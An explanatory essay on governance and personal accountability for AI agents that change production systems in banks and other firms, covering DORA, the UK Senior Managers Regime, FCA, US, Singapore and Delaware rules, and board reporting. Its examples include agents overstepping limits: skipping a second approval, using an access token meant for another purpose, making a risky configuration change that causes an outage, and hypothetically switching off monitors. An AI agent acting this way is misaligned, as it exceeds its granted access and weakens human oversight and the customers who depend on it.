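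Suppose an EU bank buys a repair agent from a software company. At 2:10 one Saturday morning, card payments slow down. The agent raises the payment service's limit on database connections from 200 to 800. The database runs out of memory, and card payments fail for three hours.

DORA makes the bank as a whole responsible for the records and largely leaves it to decide who keeps them. The last column of the table therefore shows one sensible arrangement, not a legal requirement.

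| Stage | Duty | Record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Board approves and oversees the handling of IT risk (Article 5) | Decision to let agents change payment systems, and the limits | Board secretary |
| Purchase | Bank keeps a register of its IT contracts (Article 28) | Contract, including the bank's right to the vendor's logs | Supplier management |
| Proposal at 2:10 | Bank assesses, tests and approves the change (Article 9) | Expected effect, test result, permission and way back | Change manager |
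| Change at 2:11 | Bank implements and verifies it (Article 9) | Action log and the database's readings afterwards | IT operations |
| Failure | Bank logs the incident and finds its root cause (Article 17) | Timeline, effect on customers, cause and correction | Incident manager |
| Afterwards | Bank informs the board and, if the incident is major, the authority (Articles 17 and 19) | Reports to both | Chief risk officer |

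More detailed technical standards, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), require whoever approves a change to be independent of whoever requests and implements it. An agent that approved its own change would break this rule. An arrangement like the one at AWS, where an agent inherited an engineer's exemption from a second approval, would most likely break it too.

The standards are less clear on whether software may give the approval, as Google's control layer does for some repairs. They refer to independent "functions" and do not expressly require a person. A bank could argue that a separate team approved the whole category of change in advance and that the software only applies the team's rules. This argument is plausible for restarting one copy of a service, but it would be harder to defend for a fourfold increase in database connections, whose effect depends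 on conditions that night.

The standards also let a firm make emergency changes and assess and approve them afterwards. That may be the only practical option at 2:10 on a Saturday. But an agent that repairs systems every night could turn the exception into the normal procedure, and a supervisor who saw dozens of emergency changes a week would have good reason to object.

Article 17 goes further than the EU AI Act, which does not expressly require anyone to find out why a model produced an output. The bank could report that 800 connections were too many for the database and that it has now capped them at 300. That is a true root cause, and the cap would prevent a repeat, but it does not explain why the agent chose 800, and the agent may make a similar mistake with a different setting. To find out, the bank would have to replay the decision, and it should have secured the means to do so in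 its contract with the vendor. If the vendor refuses to help, the bank remains responsible to its supervisor.

### Reasonable steps in the UK

UK law goes further and makes a named person responsible for each area of a financial firm's business. Under the Senior Managers Regime, senior managers need regulatory approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The regime has no separate post for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) told a parliamentary inquiry that they saw no need for one. At many firms, responsibility for AI is likely to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology.

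An agent's mistake alone does not make that manager liable. The regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity involved, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

A case that did not involve AI illustrates the last condition. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many lost access to their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready, without making sure that TSB had enough evidence to support them. The PRA did not need to prove that he had caused any fault in the software.

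If the Saturday failure happened at a UK bank, the chief operations officer could use several records in her defence:

- the test results on which she based the agent's authority, including how often it proposed a repair without enough evidence
- the limits she set, and proof that software enforced them
- reports of earlier incidents, with what she changed in response
- the bank's own checks of the vendor's claims

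Her position would be much weaker if the agent had already overloaded two other databases and she had renewed its authority without asking why. She would have to explain why she thought it was safe to let the agent choose the number, but not how the model arrived at 800.

### What UK regulators said in 2026

In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, Mills (2026) examined whether this regime can cope with autonomous systems. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondents wanted the regime's accountability model changed. Mills agreed that the regime works when AI supports human decisions. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports the review's concern that more autonomous and opaque systems could make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful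 human control.

Mills also wants firms to show good results through continuous monitoring, not a single validation. This suits agents well because their models can change after testing. A test report from January would give the chief operations officer poor evidence about an agent that received a new model in May.

On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists the FCA publication's three themes as governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers. Firms had welcomed the FCA's refusal to write special rules for AI but found it hard to tell how the existing rules applied. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator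 expects.

The FCA addressed agents directly on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm builds a system or buys it. Firms should be able to show that they understand the system's autonomy, the risks it creates, and the controls that would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms should consider the resilience of their suppliers' services as well as their own.

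The statement is mainly about agents that move money or arrange loans for consumers. Its principle on responsibility is general enough to cover an agent that repairs the payment system, but the FCA has given managers less detail about that case. Managers still cannot look up how many tests or what error rate would count as reasonable steps. This vagueness has some value, because a fixed list would soon be out of date and firms might do no more than it required. But it also means managers may learn the standard only when a regulator applies it to one of them.

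### Model risk guidance in the United States and Singapore

US bank supervisors have long had guidance on the risk that a faulty or misused model leads a bank into bad decisions. From 2011 the main document was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

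Most repair agents would probably have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. An agent that decides to restart a server produces a command rather than an estimate. If the agent changed a bank's credit-scoring model, the guidance would still apply to that model.

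The new guidance is also weaker than a rule. It is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. For tools outside the guidance's scope, banks choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

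A bank could still apply the guidance's idea of "effective challenge" to its agents. This means that a model's critics should have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get them fixed. At Knight, the staff who reviewed the controls worked with the business and technology units, but nobody asked what would happen if the order router failed. An expert with the power to delay an installation might have raised that question.

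The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028.

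The November 2025 draft gave the board and senior management a central role in setting up and overseeing the controls, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth* reports that the draft also expected firms to detect shifts in a system's behaviour, be able to deactivate it, and decide which changes are significant enough to require a new validation. An agent would be an obvious candidate for a new validation after its vendor replaces its model.

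MAS starts with oversight, which gives boards a year to assign responsibility before the technical controls are due. But some banks will run agents for up to two years before the guidelines on life-cycle controls take effect.

### Directors' duty to monitor in Delaware

An online shop has no financial supervisor to question its directors. In the United States, its shareholders might try to question them in court, most often under the law of Delaware, where about two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated.

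The leading case involved Caremark, a health company that paid about $250 million to settle claims over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. He also called a claim that they failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. The state's Supreme Court later settled on two grounds for liability: making no attempt to set up a reporting system, or having one and consciously ignoring the information it provided.

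*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of the first ground. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received test results showing listeria, a dangerous bacterium, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' case to continue because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable, and the parties later settled.

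Liability is rare because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. They also need detailed facts before the court will let them demand most of the company's evidence, and any damages normally go to the company rather than to them. Courts are especially reluctant to impose liability when the company suffered a business loss without breaking the law.

The case over SolarWinds, a software company, is closely relevant to AI agents. Attackers hid malicious code in one of its updates, which thousands of customers installed. Shareholders sued, alleging that the committees responsible for cybersecurity had told the full board nothing about it for more than two years. A Delaware court dismissed the claim in 2022. It considered the oversight poor but saw no sign of bad faith.

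By that standard, the directors of the online shop would face little risk of liability if an agent restarted the wrong checkout server. A company whose agents maintain hospital equipment would be closer to Blue Bell, since people could die and safety laws would apply. Its directors would be most at risk if they received no reports on the agents, or if they did nothing after reading that agents had repeatedly switched off monitors. A Delaware court ruled in 2023 that senior officers also have a similar duty within their own areas.

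### What a board can usefully ask for

Directors can ask for a short report on the agents that have write access, meaning permission to change a production system. They do not need to read reasoning traces.

| Request | What the report should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Each agent with write access, the systems it can change, its autonomy level and its current model version | The security team finds an agent that is not on the list |
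| Owners | One named executive for each agent, and the date of the last review of its authority | The owner has left the company or cannot say what the agent may do |
| Incidents | Harmful, reversed and blocked changes, alongside the total number of changes | Thousands of changes and no reported mistakes |
| Emergency stop | Date of the last test, time until the last command stopped, and the state of the systems afterwards | The company has tested the stop only on a test copy |

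The inventory comes first because a company cannot assign an owner to an agent it has not listed. The company should compile it from the access system, which shows every identity with permission to make changes, rather than by surveying managers, who may forget an agent or not know that an engineer's coding tool runs under the engineer's own permissions. PocketOS would also have needed an inventory of access tokens, because its agent used one that the company had created for another purpose.

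Incidents that did no damage belong in the report because the board can learn from them before a similar mistake causes a large loss. Knight's error with the test data cost $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of what it lost the following year. If a director had asked which other systems could send orders by mistake, the answer would have included SMARS. To answer such questions about agents, management has to describe the type of mistake, such as acting on old data, as well as the server involved.

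The test of the emergency stop should include the decision to use it. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. A useful test would give the engineer on duty an agent that is making harmful changes, measure how long the engineer takes to stop it, and check whether queued commands still run and whether any changes are left half finished.

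Few boards seem ready to ask these questions. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, 31% said AI was not on their board's agenda, and two-thirds said their board had limited or no knowledge or experience of it. Both figures had improved since Deloitte's previous survey. They concern AI in general and do not measure how many boards receive a list of agents with write access, which is probably a much smaller number.

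### Whether a named person will understand the agent

A regulator can name a responsible manager without knowing how a model works. The manager then has a reason to find out, because she may have to defend her decision to rely on it. Before any damage occurs, she can refuse to buy an agent, limit what it can change, or insist that the vendor keep old model versions for replays. A bank manager is in a better position to make such demands than a customer whose card payment has failed.

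Knight's certificate shows why signed statements shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Counting the supporting report, nine senior people signed statements about the controls. All believed that Knight complied, and none noticed that the wording was wrong. Managers who approve agents could make the same mistake by signing a statement that each agent is "subject to appropriate human oversight", even if its reviewers approve nearly every request.

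The TSB case suggests how to discourage people from signing off on systems they don't understand. The PRA examined what Abarca had checked, and his belief that the supplier was ready did not protect him. A firm can apply the same test before anything fails. When owners renew an agent's authority, the firm could require them to state what the agent has got wrong since the last review and what would make them suspend it. An owner who cannot answer does not understand the agent well enough to sign, even if every document is in order.

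A bank can replay the agent's decisions, but it cannot make the model's provider explain something the provider does not know. The responsible manager then has to decide whether the limits on the agent and the emergency stop are good enough without an explanation. If they are not, she should withhold the agent's authority to change production systems. The rules work badly if she can be punished for a failure but her superiors can overrule her refusal.

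Personal liability can also make managers too cautious about using agents. A manager who would be held liable for an agent's mistake but gain little from its successes may prefer tired engineers who make more mistakes, because human mistakes are easier to explain. A regulator can reduce this risk by comparing the agent's record with that of the people it replaced. Firms would then need to count human errors as carefully as the agent's, which many do not do.

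A named owner seems worth having wherever an agent can change an important system, because naming one takes little effort and does not depend on progress in reading models' reasoning. The UK standard gives managers more reason to investigate than Delaware's, because a Delaware director who has set up a basic reporting system and reads the reports is fairly safe from liability. It is hard to measure how much harm either standard prevents. Knight and TSB are known because their changes failed, but a change that a manager stopped after asking for better evidence would seldom appear in a public record.
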